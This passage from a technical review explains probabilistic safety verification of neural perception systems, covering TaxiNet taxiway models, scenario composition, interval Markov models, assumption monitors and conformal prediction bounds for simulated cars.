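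These sizes show that the monitor effectively tracks where the aircraft must be, by working out the controller's command from each reading. Three strips and three headings make nine combinations, two of which the aircraft can never reach safely: the left strip with a right heading, and the right strip with a left heading. The remaining seven match the seven states of the assumption, and the same count for 101 strips gives 303 − 2, or 301. The tracking works because the model aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way. A real aircraft on a wet taxiway in a crosswind could drift away from the position the monitor has calculated, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

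The monitor also does not improve the network. In the three-strip model, it stops exactly the runs that would otherwise have failed. According to the published tables, these are 7.7% of runs within two moves and 15.5% within three. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of a stop approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

Without the monitor, the three-strip model gives a 13.4% chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves, compared with 0.91% in the probabilistic paper's five-strip model. The risk of turning too far is similar in both, at 2.1% and 1.7%. Most of the difference comes from the number of strips, because leaving the taxiway from the centre takes two bad moves in the three-strip model and three in the five-strip model. A confidence interval for the table does not cover error caused by dividing the taxiway into strips.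 *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) models the aircraft's motion without strips, calculating its sideways speed directly from its heading.

### One table for each condition

The 11,108 images mix bright and dark scenes. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* and found that TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight in the dark, TaxiNet most often reads it as heading left.

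Watson and colleagues build a separate table and Markov chain for each condition. A scenario is a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps of bright light. They summarise it with a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$. Entry $b_i$ is the probability of failure when the aircraft starts in state $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the probability that it starts in state $i$ and ends safely in state $j$. Two scenarios in succession have the summary

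$$(A_1A_2,\; b_1 + A_1 b_2).$$

The aircraft fails either in the first scenario or in the second, after starting it wherever the first one left off. In a small example from the paper, there are two safe states and

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0.6 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.7\end{bmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{bmatrix}0.2\\ 0.1\end{bmatrix}.$$

If the aircraft starts in the first state, its probability of failure in two such scenarios is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 34%.

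Watson and colleagues applied this to 40 steps of taxiing. The next table gives the worst-case probability of failure for two kinds of start. In a good start, the aircraft is at least 90% likely to be on the centre line and heading straight, and in a bad start, it is at least 90% likely to be in the far right strip.

| Light | Good start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
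| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One pooled table throughout | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The order of the scenarios matters because each one affects where the aircraft starts the next. In bright light, the controller can bring a badly placed aircraft back to the line before darkness falls, but after a dark scenario the aircraft is often near the edge when the light returns. The figures come from estimated tables without confidence intervals, so they are not bounds in the sense used for ScenicProver. Watson and colleagues advise treating the high probabilities with skepticism.

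The other example is a model of a small racing car that uses a laser scanner to navigate straights, left turns and right turns. From a good start, the car never fails on four straights, but it fails in at most 6.9% of runs with four right turns and at most 33.8% of runs with four left turns. An engineer could therefore allow it on a clockwise circuit but not on an anticlockwise one.

### Bounds for an unknown sequence of conditions

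Engineers may not know in advance how the light will change or how long a run will last. For this, Watson and colleagues provide an "acceleration rule". It requires a condition on the aircraft's probable positions, such as a limit on the chance that it is near the edge. Suppose that whenever this condition holds at the start of a scenario, the aircraft fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and that the condition holds again for the runs that survive. If this is true of every scenario on the list, then $k$ scenarios in any order lead to failure with probability at most

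$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

A solver checks the two requirements, and the result applies to any number of scenarios. For bright light alone, the rule works with $\varepsilon$ = 1%, which gives an upper bound of 9.6% for ten scenarios and 63% for a hundred. For any mixture of bright and dark, the rule needs $\varepsilon$ = 30.6%, and the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios.

The rule can greatly overestimate the probability of failure, because it treats every scenario as if it were as likely to fail as the worst one. For tracks made of right turns and straights, it must assume a 13% failure probability per segment, which gives 43% over four segments. The exact probability for four right turns is at most 6.9% from a good start and 21.3% from a poor one on the right of the track. For tracks that may also include left turns, the rule must assume 74% per segment. It is most useful when the system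 can keep the failure probability at zero, as the racing car does on any number of straights.

### When errors persist

All these chains assume that a reading depends only on the current state, or on the state and the lighting. But successive images from a moving aircraft show nearly the same scene, so whatever misled the network in one image is likely to be in the next.

In the three-state example, suppose low sun causes all the misreadings and affects one run in five. In those runs, the camera system misreads the centre half the time and the edge every time. Averaged over all runs, the error rates are still 10% and 20%, so a test on separate images would produce the same table. But the probability of being off the taxiway after two moves is 1/5 × 50% × 100%, or 10%, five times the 2% that the chain predicts.

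The published tables for TaxiNet leave similar room for error. In the three-strip model, the usual failure starts when the network reads a straight heading as left, so the controller turns right. The network then reads the new right heading as straight or left, and the aircraft continues to the right. The model gives these two mistakes probabilities of 29.4% and 25.7%, so the probability of both is 7.6% if they are independent. In both cases the network reads the heading as further left than it is, so one cause, such as a shadow across the taxiway, could produce both mistakes. If whatever caused the second mistake had always caused the first as well, the probability of both would be 25.7%.

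The effect is much larger when the mistakes are rare and failure takes several in a row. If the network misreads 1% of images, the probability that a given run of images is entirely misread depends on how likely one misreading is to follow another:

| Chance that a misreading follows a misreading | Three in a row | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
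| 50% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 90% | 1 in 123 | 1 in 152 |

Over a thousand successive readings, the probability of getting three misreadings in a row at least once is about 0.1% in the independent case and more than 50% in the 90% case.

The comparison with whole-system testing also depends on whether errors are independent. About 690 images without a misreading show, at 99.9% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If errors were independent, the chain could cube this bound and conclude that the probability of three misreadings in a row is below one in a million. A whole-system test would need 6.9 million clean runs to support the same claim, as for the drone. But if a misreading is 90% likely to follow another, the true probability is about 8,100 times the one the chain gives. A whole-system test with realistic image sequences avoids this error because each run includes whatever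 persistence there is.

The time step makes the independence assumption look even less natural. At a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, an aircraft with a heading of between 12 and 35 degrees takes roughly one to three seconds to cross a strip 3.2 metres wide, and a camera takes many pictures in that time. If the network misreads 10% of images and a failure requires a full second of misreadings, a model with one reading per second gives a failure probability of 10%, while a model with ten independent readings per second gives one in ten billion. But if all ten pictures show the same shadow, the extra readings do not make the aircraft any safer.

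The run-time guard depends on the same assumption when it takes another picture after a rejection. It rejects 17.9% of images, so the probability of three rejections in a row would be 0.57% if each new picture were independent. If a rejection were followed by another 90% of the time, the probability would be 14.5%, and the aircraft would hand over to the pilot far more often than the model predicts.

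Persistence does not always increase the risk. If a network always places the aircraft one metre too far left, the aircraft simply follows a line one metre to the right. Persistence also matters less when errors are so common that most runs in poor conditions fail anyway, as the results for bright and dark scenes show. Using the pooled table is equivalent to choosing the lighting at random at every step. TaxiNet's accuracy is 70% overall, 91% in bright images and 54% in dark ones, which implies that about 43% of the images are bright. If the lighting instead stayed the same for the whole run, the average failure probability from a good start would be roughly 0.43 × 3.0% + 0.57 × 55.1%, or 33%, close to the pooled 30.7%. For an aircraft that starts near the centre with any heading, the same calculation gives 44%, slightly below the pooled 46%. The pooled table therefore estimates the average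 fairly well here, but it overstates the failure probability about tenfold for a run in bright light.

Separate tables for bright and dark conditions deal with persistent lighting, but not with a shadow or a worn patch of paint that causes misreadings for a few seconds. A more general remedy is to record in the state whether the last reading was wrong. This doubles the number of states, which PRISM could easily handle, and requires two error rates for each position, one after a correct reading and one after a misreading. Engineers would have to measure these rates from image sequences in their original order. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that simulators naturally produce such sequences.

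## Testing whether the evidence holds in a new environment

The tables for TaxiNet record its errors on one set of images. Its error rates may differ at an airport with different paint or in snow, and the failure probabilities calculated from the tables may then be wrong. A table with separate entries for each position can remain valid when the controller changes, as Scarbro and Mangal pointed out, but not when the scene looks different.

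*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, by Jordan Peper, Yan Miao, Sayan Mitra and Ivan Ruchkin, describes a method that models the system with a range for each error rate and calculates the lowest probability of success those ranges allow. The method then uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the ranges still hold. Peper presented the paper at a conference in 2025 (University of Florida, *jordan presents vv for vision at atva*).

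### A model with ranges for its probabilities

The group divides the possible states of the system into tiles, such as squares of floor, and collects a fixed number of perception readings in each. The Clopper–Pearson formula then gives lower and upper limits on the probability of each reading that occurs in a tile. In the mountain-car example below, each tile has 100 samples and 11 possible error sizes. At 95% confidence for the tile, an error size that occurs in 20 of the 100 samples has a probability between about 10% and 34%.

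To model movement, the software then takes each combination of tile and reading, applies the controller's command at the tile's corners, and lists every tile the system might enter. The result is an interval Markov decision process. Unlike the Markov chains in the taxiway example, it uses ranges for probabilities and allows a single reading to lead to several possible tiles with no probabilities attached.

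PRISM then finds the lowest probability of success that the model allows. Suppose a robot's reading of its target can be accurate, slightly off or far off:

| Reading | Observed rate | Allowed range | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 68% | 60–75% | 99% |
| Slightly off | 27% | 20–35% | 95% |
| Far off | 5% | 2–8% | 50% |

The observed rates give a 95.5% chance of success. In the worst case, 8% of readings are far off, 32% are slightly off and 60% are accurate, which lowers the chance of success to 93.8%. PRISM uses the worst-case rates at every step, and the worst tile whenever the robot might enter more than one.

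### The nested guarantee

The result contains one probability inside another. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the data used to build the model, $\tau$ a run of the real system, and $\varphi$ the safety claim. Then

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Pr_{\tau}(\tau \models \varphi) \ge 1-\beta\Big] \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The inner probability is the share of runs that meet the claim, and $1-\beta$ is the lower bound on it from PRISM. The outer probability, $1-\alpha$, is the confidence in that bound, in the same sense as for bounds from counted runs. If all the true error rates lie within their ranges and the model includes every possible movement, the real system is one of the cases PRISM analyzed, so its probability of meeting the claim is at least the worst-case value, $1-\beta$.

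The algorithm, as printed, does not fully meet these conditions. It divides the permitted error $\alpha$ among the readings in a tile, but not among the tiles. With 576 tiles and $\alpha$ = 5%, up to 29 tiles on average could have a wrong range, but the guarantee requires all the ranges to be right at once. Correcting this would make the mountain car's ranges roughly 60% wider. The algorithm also calculates ranges only for readings that occur in the data, although a reading absent from 100 samples could still have a probability of up to 5.9%.

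The last weakness is the use of corners. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) that corners are enough when the motion is linear, but that nonlinear motion needs an extra margin. For example, squaring sends both −1 and 1 to 1, but sends 0, which lies between them, to 0. In both of the group's experiments, the model included every movement in the recorded runs. This is good evidence that the corners worked there, but it does not prove that no movement is missing.

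Tests can also bound the total probability of the cases they missed. In an example from the tutorial, 10,000 random samples are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that movements absent from the samples have a total probability of at most 9.35%. Reducing that bound to 1% would take at least 850,000 samples by the same formula.

### The waypoint experiment

The first experiment simulates an agent on a square 12 units wide. The agent starts in one corner and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps of at most 0.7 units each, without hitting the barricades along two sides. It knows its own position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position contains random noise that shrinks as the agent approaches. The group divided the square into 576 tiles, each half a unit wide, and used 200 estimates in each tile, or 115,200 in all.

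All 1,000 direct test runs succeeded, which puts the success rate between 99.47% and 100% at 99% confidence. For the same system, the composed model in PRISM gave a range of 58.37% to 100%. Both ranges are consistent with a system that almost never fails, but the composed model allows a failure rate as high as 41.63%, nearly eighty times the 0.53% upper limit from direct testing.

Much of the loss comes from rounding positions into tiles. The model treats an agent that has just entered a tile the same as one about to leave it, so it allows movements that no real agent could make in succession. It contains about five times as many movements between tiles as the real system. Some of these are loops, in which the agent ends a step in the tile where it started. A real agent soon leaves the tile, but PRISM can repeat the loop until the 100 steps run out.

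Worst-case choices add to the loss because the real noise has one fixed distribution at each position, while PRISM can use whichever distribution in the range does the most harm and can change it at every step. More data would narrow the ranges but would not remove the loops.

### Results for different tile sizes

The group repeated the calculation for four tile sizes at 95% confidence. The validity score in the table, described below, is the group's estimate of how well the model covers new data.

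| Tile width | Guaranteed success | Validity score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 0.406 |

Smaller tiles should help, partly because they fit the round goal better. If only tiles that lie entirely inside the goal count as reaching it, one-unit tiles cover 32% of its area and half-unit tiles cover 64%. The better fit cannot explain why the guarantee rises tenfold when the tile width drops from 0.8 to 0.75, because the covered area barely changes.

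These figures also conflict with others from the same experiment. For half-unit tiles at 95% confidence, a separate list of ten starting positions gives guarantees between 69.09% and 84.30%, all well below 99.98%. The paper describes the noise once as constant and once as varying with distance, so the calculations may have used different settings. The conflict affects the comparison with whole-system testing, because 99.98% would be better than the direct tests' 99.47%, while 58.37% or 69.09% is far worse.

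The reported guarantees also seem inconsistent with the length of the agent's step. When a tile is wider than 0.7 units, an agent at its near edge cannot cross it in one step, so a model that keeps every possible movement must include a loop there. PRISM could choose that loop every time, which should make the guarantee zero. Yet the reported guarantees for the three larger widths are all above zero, and the one for 0.75 is 69.5%. The software may remove some loops or use information that the published algorithm omits.

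Peper and colleagues describe how to remove loops by testing. If 100 random starts in a tile all lead out of it within ten steps, then at least 97.7% of starts do so, at 90% confidence. The tutorial gives 79% because it uses the number of steps in the formula instead of the number of runs. Even with the correct figure, up to 2.3% of starts might stay longer, so removing the loop turns a certain statement about the model into a probable one. Another option is to choose better tile boundaries, and *$S^3$* (2026) optimises their positions.

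### Scoring a new environment

To validate the model in a new environment, the group records runs there and counts the readings in each tile. It treats every possible set of reading probabilities as equally plausible at first, then uses Bayes' rule to update their plausibility from the counts. The software draws many sets at random in proportion to their updated plausibility, and the tile's score is the share that falls within the old ranges.

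If the model covers the new environment with probability $1-\gamma$, the guarantee becomes

$$\Pr\Big[\Pr_{\tau'}(\tau' \models \varphi) \ge 1-\beta\Big] \ge 1-\gamma ,$$

where $\tau'$ is a run in the new environment. Like the assessor's confidence in the winter-driving example, $1-\gamma$ is a degree of belief, so it does not have the same meaning as $1-\alpha$ in the original guarantee.

The starting assumption can matter a lot when data are scarce. In one of the paper's examples, a tile has 28 readings spread over four of the 11 possible error sizes. The method adds one imaginary reading for each error size, so the seven that never occurred still receive 7/39, or 18%, of the expected probability. This may be one reason scores stay well below 1 even when nothing has changed.

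To create shifted environments, the group added a constant offset to the agent's estimate of the waypoint. It recorded 1,000 runs in each environment.

| Environment | Success rate | Validity score |
|---|---|---|
| No offset (four datasets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Offset of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.00 |
| Offset of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.00 |
| Offset of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.00 |

All ten shifted environments scored zero, so any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly. But these are easy cases, because the goal has a radius of 2 units and an agent with any of these offsets aims outside it. The shifted group excludes offsets between 0 and 2.45 because an environment counted as shifted only if its measured success rate was clearly below the model's 58.37%. The experiment therefore does not show how the score behaves when success falls from 100% to 90% or 70%, where an engineer would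 most need a warning.

Whole-system testing would have found all ten shifts with much less data. If an agent succeeds half the time, the chance that 20 runs in a row all succeed is about one in a million. The 1,000 runs recorded in each environment also give the new success rate directly, to within about four percentage points. A composed model is more useful when engineers can collect images in the new environment but cannot yet run the system there, or when they want to check several controllers against the same perception data.

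### From the scores of tiles to a guarantee

The old model covers the new environment only if the reading probabilities in every tile lie within their ranges. However, the group summarises the tiles by their median score, because tiles with few readings get very low scores that would dominate a more cautious summary.

A median can stay the same despite a serious local change. If 144 of the 576 tiles score zero and the others score 0.8, the median is still 0.8. Those 144 tiles could be the ones next to a barricade or at the dark end of a road.

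Each tile's score comes from its own data and starting assumption, so the probability that all the tiles are covered is the product of their scores. Even the lowest score, which the group describes as the conservative choice, overstates this probability. If all 576 tiles scored 0.99, the median and the minimum would both be 0.99, but the product would be 0.003. In the best unshifted dataset, half the tiles score 0.78 or less, so the product is effectively zero. The published scores are therefore useful for detecting large shifts, but they do not provide the confidence the second guarantee requires.

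The product can be low even when the system is safe. A network may violate the ranges because it has become more accurate, or may violate them only in tiles that the agent never visits. Engineers could limit the check to the tiles that affect the result, and the group suggests concentrating on those the system is most likely to enter. If 40 tiles mattered, a score of 99.75% in each would give at least 90% for all of them together, by the union bound. If a tile's true probabilities lie inside the ranges, its score approaches 1 with enough new data.

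Wider ranges also raise the scores, but they let PRISM use more harmful probabilities, which lowers the guaranteed success rate. Both experiments showed this trade-off as $\alpha$ varied.

### The mountain car

The other experiment uses the mountain-car problem, a standard test for learned controllers in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The track runs from −1.2 to 0.6, and the car must reach 0.45 within 200 steps. A neural network estimates the car's position from a grainy image. In one sample image with the noise level used for the model, the estimate is off by 0.25, about a seventh of the track's length.

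With 1,008 tiles and 100 images in each, the group obtained a guarantee of 99.91% both for a car starting at position 0.2 with a speed of 0.07 per step and for one starting at 0.3 with a speed of 0.06. Both cars start near the top of the hill and are moving quickly, so they need only three or four steps to reach the goal. The group reports no guarantee for the usual task, where the car starts at rest near the bottom of the valley. That task is much harder to verify because errors can accumulate over many more steps.

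The paper validated this model on 50 new episodes with the same image noise, and tested shifted environments only with the waypoint agent. According to the paper, the method's main limitation is scale. Even this two-dimensional problem produced about 23,000 possible movements, and the number of tiles grows rapidly as engineers add quantities such as heading or the positions of other cars.

Another approach is to adjust the guarantee to the new conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) assumes that one observable quantity, such as traffic density, describes the change. A generative model produces artificial data for the current density, and the planner uses them to calculate regions that should contain the other road users with a chosen probability. The planner enlarges these regions to allow for differences between artificial and real data. The guarantee can stay valid as traffic gets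 heavier, but only if density accounts for the shift and the regions are enlarged enough. The published tests took place in a simulator.

### Monitoring assumptions while the system runs

Conditions can also change after engineers finish testing. Zheng and colleagues argue that verification should therefore also produce checks for use during operation. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) develops such checks for systems whose safety proof depends on several assumptions.

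Each assumption has a monitor that uses recent sensor readings to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. A monitor is well calibrated if, among all the moments when it outputs 80%, the assumption holds in 80%. Raw outputs are often too extreme, so Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with Platt scaling:

$$m'=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(c\,\ln\frac{m}{1-m}+d\big)} .$$

Here $m$ is the original output and $m'$ is the corrected one. The numbers $c$ and $d$ are fitted to recorded cases in which engineers know whether the assumption held. With $c=-0.5$ and $d=0$, an output of 99% becomes 91% and an output of 1% becomes 9%. The fitting procedure can penalise overestimates more heavily than underestimates.

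If the proof needs two assumptions to hold, the simplest combined estimate is the product of the two monitors' outputs. For outputs of 90% and 60%, the product is 54%. This is exact if the assumptions are independent and the monitors are perfectly calibrated. Without independence, the union bound gives at least 50%. A shared cause of violation makes the product more cautious, because violations then tend to coincide and leave more runs with none. Ruchkin and colleagues, by contrast, call the product cautious unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. The product is too optimistic when one assumption tends to fail while the other holds.

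Their lower bound for the product also allows for calibration errors. If the combined output is $x$ and the two monitors are wrong by at most $e_1$ and $e_2$, both assumptions hold with probability at least $(x-e_1)(x-e_2)$, provided that $x$ is larger than both errors and certain independence conditions hold. Even with no calibration errors, a combined output of 90% guarantees only an 81% probability that both assumptions hold.

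### An underwater vehicle with a stuck fin

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in a detailed simulation of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The vehicle approaches the pipe and must turn sharply to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. In about a third of runs, a fin sticks and limits the turn.

The safety proof assumes that the vehicle's position and heading lie in a region from which the proof succeeded, and that its movement matches the model. One monitor checks the first assumption with a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions and headings and gives more weight to those that match the sensor readings. The monitor outputs the share of the weight inside that region. A second monitor checks the other assumption by testing whether the last four observations could have come from the model.

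The following table shows how well the monitors and their combinations predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher output than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average error is the typical difference between the output and the observed frequency of safety. A negative value for the largest overestimate means the outputs were too low throughout.

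| Monitor | Ranking score | Average error | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | 0.796 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Movement | 0.659 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.821 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.807 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Product squared | 0.821 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.917 | 0.140 | 0.220 |

Every combination ranked moments better than either monitor alone, though the product was only slightly better than the position monitor. However, the weighted average, the squared product and the Bayesian method had larger average calibration errors than the position monitor. Logistic regression and the Bayesian method need data recorded from both monitors at once, whereas engineers can calibrate the monitors separately if they use the product.

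Penalizing overestimates more heavily made the product conservative throughout, but tripled its average error to 0.310. On a version of the mountain car, the same penalty barely reduced the product's largest overestimate, because one of its monitors was still overconfident at outputs above 90%.

The product's lower bound is very weak for the underwater vehicle. Under neutral calibration, the largest measured errors of the two monitors averaged 0.41 and 0.317. If these were the true limits, a combined output of 90% would guarantee a probability of only about 29%. The 3,880 moments used for scoring also come from just 194 runs, so they provide much less evidence than 3,880 independent moments would.

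The monitors worked as predictors partly because broken assumptions usually led to failure. When at least one assumption was false, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. In the braking example, by contrast, a perception error could break the contract without bringing the cars close together. A monitor of that contract would raise many false alarms and might trigger hazardous braking.

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) applies a related correction to camera images. The method scores how unusual an image looks and how uncertain a learned model is about what will happen next, then uses both scores to adjust the predicted probability of safety. The second score can reveal a problem such as a damaged actuator even when the image looks normal.

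### Which assumptions researchers state

Engineers can monitor an assumption only if someone has identified it. A November 2025 survey, funded by the grant described in NSF's *CAREER*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems published between 2014 and 2024. It labelled each assumption with one or more subjects.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
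|---|---|
| The model and its validity | 53.8% |
| The environment, people, faults and outside resources | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, starting conditions and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Few assumptions about sensing and perception are stated, even though many guarantees depend on them. Neural networks also tend to appear as part of a general model, with no stated limits on the network's own behavior. Many safety guarantees, such as the one in the mountain-car experiment, hold only from certain starting positions, so they are hard to compare or reuse.

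One paper in the survey bases its guarantee on an explicit sensing assumption, that no more than a stated number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length. A monitor could check this by counting the missing measurements. Unlike an average error rate, the condition also limits how long an outage can last.

These percentages show how often papers state assumptions, not how often anyone has checked them. The survey recommends that researchers state the conditions their sensors must meet, measure how the guarantee changes as those conditions worsen, and separate the two probabilities in the nested guarantee. Its sample favours papers on modelling and verification, so the percentages may differ in industry, where companies may test assumptions that academic papers leave out.

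## Mountain car and racing car: measured error bounds inside a proof

The models of the taxiway and the waypoint agent needed a probability for each possible perception error. A safety proof can instead use only a limit on the size of the errors. Engineers measure this limit on recorded runs, then prove that the system stays safe for any errors within it. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) apply this method to a simulated mountain car and a small racing car. They aim for a guarantee that holds in 95% of runs.

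### From past errors to a limit

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit for the next one. Suppose a camera system has made nine errors of these sizes, in centimetres, from smallest to largest:

1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11, 15, 30

If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall in any of ten intervals: below 1 cm, between 1 and 2 cm, and so on up to above 30 cm. Eight of these intervals lie below 15 cm, so the next error has an 80% chance of being below 15 cm.

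In general, with $n$ past errors and a permitted failure probability $\alpha$, the limit is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 95%, nine errors give $k=10$. There is no tenth error, so the method gives no finite limit. It needs at least 19.

The method works for any model and any distribution of errors, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. A bad network gets a large limit. The method requires that the old and new errors be equally likely to occur in any order. Successive errors in one run fail this condition because neighbouring images look alike. Engineers therefore take one number from each run, such as its largest error, and treat each run as one data point. The resulting limit covers every time step of a new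 run at once.

### From a limit to a proof

For each time step, reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. Suppose a robot approaches position zero by moving half the distance it reads, and each reading can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres. The robot starts between 1.0 and 1.2 metres away. Without errors, its first move would take it to between 0.5 and 0.6 metres. The error can shift this by 0.1 either way, so the robot ends up between 0.4 and 0.7. After two moves it is between 0.1 and 0.45. Continuing the calculation shows that it never goes more than 0.2 metres past zero.

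If readings can be wrong by 0.4 metres, the same calculation allows the robot to approach −0.4. With a wall at −0.3, the proof then fails, although it succeeds with the smaller error limit.

The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so Geng and colleagues use Verisig, a tool that encloses them in simpler, slightly larger sets. These overestimates accumulate, and a loose error limit early in a run can make all the later sets much too large.

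The car can leave the computed sets only if an error has exceeded its limit. So if all the errors in a run stay within their limits with probability at least 95%, the car stays inside the sets with at least that probability. In contract terms, the perception contract holds in at least 95% of runs, and the proof adds nothing to the failure probability.

The proof also holds for errors in any order, so persistent errors, which caused problems for the taxiway model, do not invalidate it if they stay within the limit.

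### Limits for time steps and for regions

A single limit for the whole run has to allow for the worst place on the track, even where the network is accurate. Engineers could instead set a limit for each time step and combine them by the union bound. Dividing the permitted 5% equally among 90 steps leaves about 0.056% for each. A finite limit at that level requires at least 1,799 runs, and with 2,000 runs the limit for each step is the largest error observed at that step. Much of this caution is unnecessary because a run with a large error at one step often has large errors at the next few too, and the union bound counts them as separate failures.

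In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) avoid the union bound by weighting each time step. They take the largest weighted error in each run and apply conformal prediction once. If errors are typically ten times larger at the end of a run than at the start, an error at the start might get ten times the weight. Geng and colleagues use this time-based method for comparison.

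Time can be a poor predictor of error, however. If a car reaches a dark corner at step 30 in one run and step 45 in another, the time-based limits must be large for that whole period. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions and set a limit for each. For every run, they record the largest error while the car was in each region.

Suppose engineers have 999 runs of a car that crosses three regions. They allow failures in 1% of runs in each of two easy regions and in 3% in the hard one:

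| Region | Share of the 5% | Error that sets the limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left slope | 1% | 990th smallest | 0.03 |
| Valley | 1% | 990th smallest | 0.05 |
| Right slope | 3% | 970th smallest | 0.20 |

By the union bound, a new run breaks at least one limit with probability at most 5%. A single limit for the whole run would be the 950th smallest of the runs' largest errors, perhaps 0.18. Compared with that, the regional limits are slightly looser on the right slope but several times tighter elsewhere. With equal shares of the 5%, the right slope would need the 984th smallest error, perhaps 0.23. Giving this harder region a larger share lowers its limit considerably and raises the others only a little.

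Geng and colleagues choose the boundaries and shares with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 1,000 random candidates. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest with recombined and altered versions of the ones it kept. It favours small limits in places that the car visits often and early in the run. The final limits have to be set using different runs, because the search fits the boundaries too closely to the runs it uses.

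### Results for the mountain car

This mountain car starts at rest near the bottom of the valley and runs for 90 steps, unlike the car in the interval-model experiment. One neural network estimates its position from a greyscale image, and another chooses the thrust. In the preliminary version of the work, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the controller receives the true velocity because a single image does not show speed.

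Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the limits and 2,000 to test them. The perception network was trained on sharp images with varying contrast, but the images in all 4,000 runs were blurred. The limits therefore account for this blur, but not for a further change after calibration, such as fog.

The table gives results for equal shares and for the time-based method at its best setting. The total size is the sum of the widths of the position sets at all 90 steps. Coverage is the percentage of test runs in which every perception error stayed within its limit, so it does not measure how many runs were safe.

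| Method | Total size | Largest width | Computation (hours) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 0.203 | 100.1 | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| Time-based | 5.508 | 0.177 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduces the total size of the sets of possible positions by 21% compared with the time-based method, but takes about five times as much computation because Verisig has to follow each part of a set separately, with its own error limit, whenever the set crosses a boundary between regions. Four regions give sets only 4% smaller than the time-based method, for more than twice the computation, and two or three regions give larger sets. Letting the algorithm choose unequal shares made little difference, giving a total of 4.362 with seven regions.

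The difference between 95.2% and 94.2% coverage is only 20 test runs. Random variation in the test runs gives each figure a standard error of about half a percentage point, and random variation in the calibration runs adds about as much again. Both results are consistent with a true coverage of 95%.

The set sizes probably apply to only a fifth of the starting positions. The runs start anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, but Waite and colleagues calculated their table for starts between −0.51 and −0.49. Geng and colleagues list 200 starting intervals of 0.0001 each, which add up to the same width. The 95% is an average over all starts, so it may not hold for the middle fifth. If every run that broke a limit had started in that fifth, a quarter of the runs starting there would have broken one. Waite and colleagues also plotted the sets for the full range with seven regions, and the 95% applies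 directly to those.

### Results for the racing car

The racing car is one-tenth scale and takes a corner in a hallway. A neural network and a particle filter use laser scans to estimate how far the car's position and heading are from a reference path. The controller then steers 15 degrees left or right, depending on the sign of the combined estimate. Geng and colleagues again simulated 4,000 runs, each lasting five seconds, and divided the floor into rectangular regions. Most of the large errors occurred near the corner.

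With nine regions and unequal shares, the sets had a total area of 2.456 square metres and stayed at least 20.95 cm from the walls. The time-based method's smallest area was 2.469 square metres, with a distance of 19.82 cm. The nine-region sets were about half a percent smaller and about one centimetre farther from the walls, for a similar amount of computation. With only four regions, the proved distance fell to about 16 cm.

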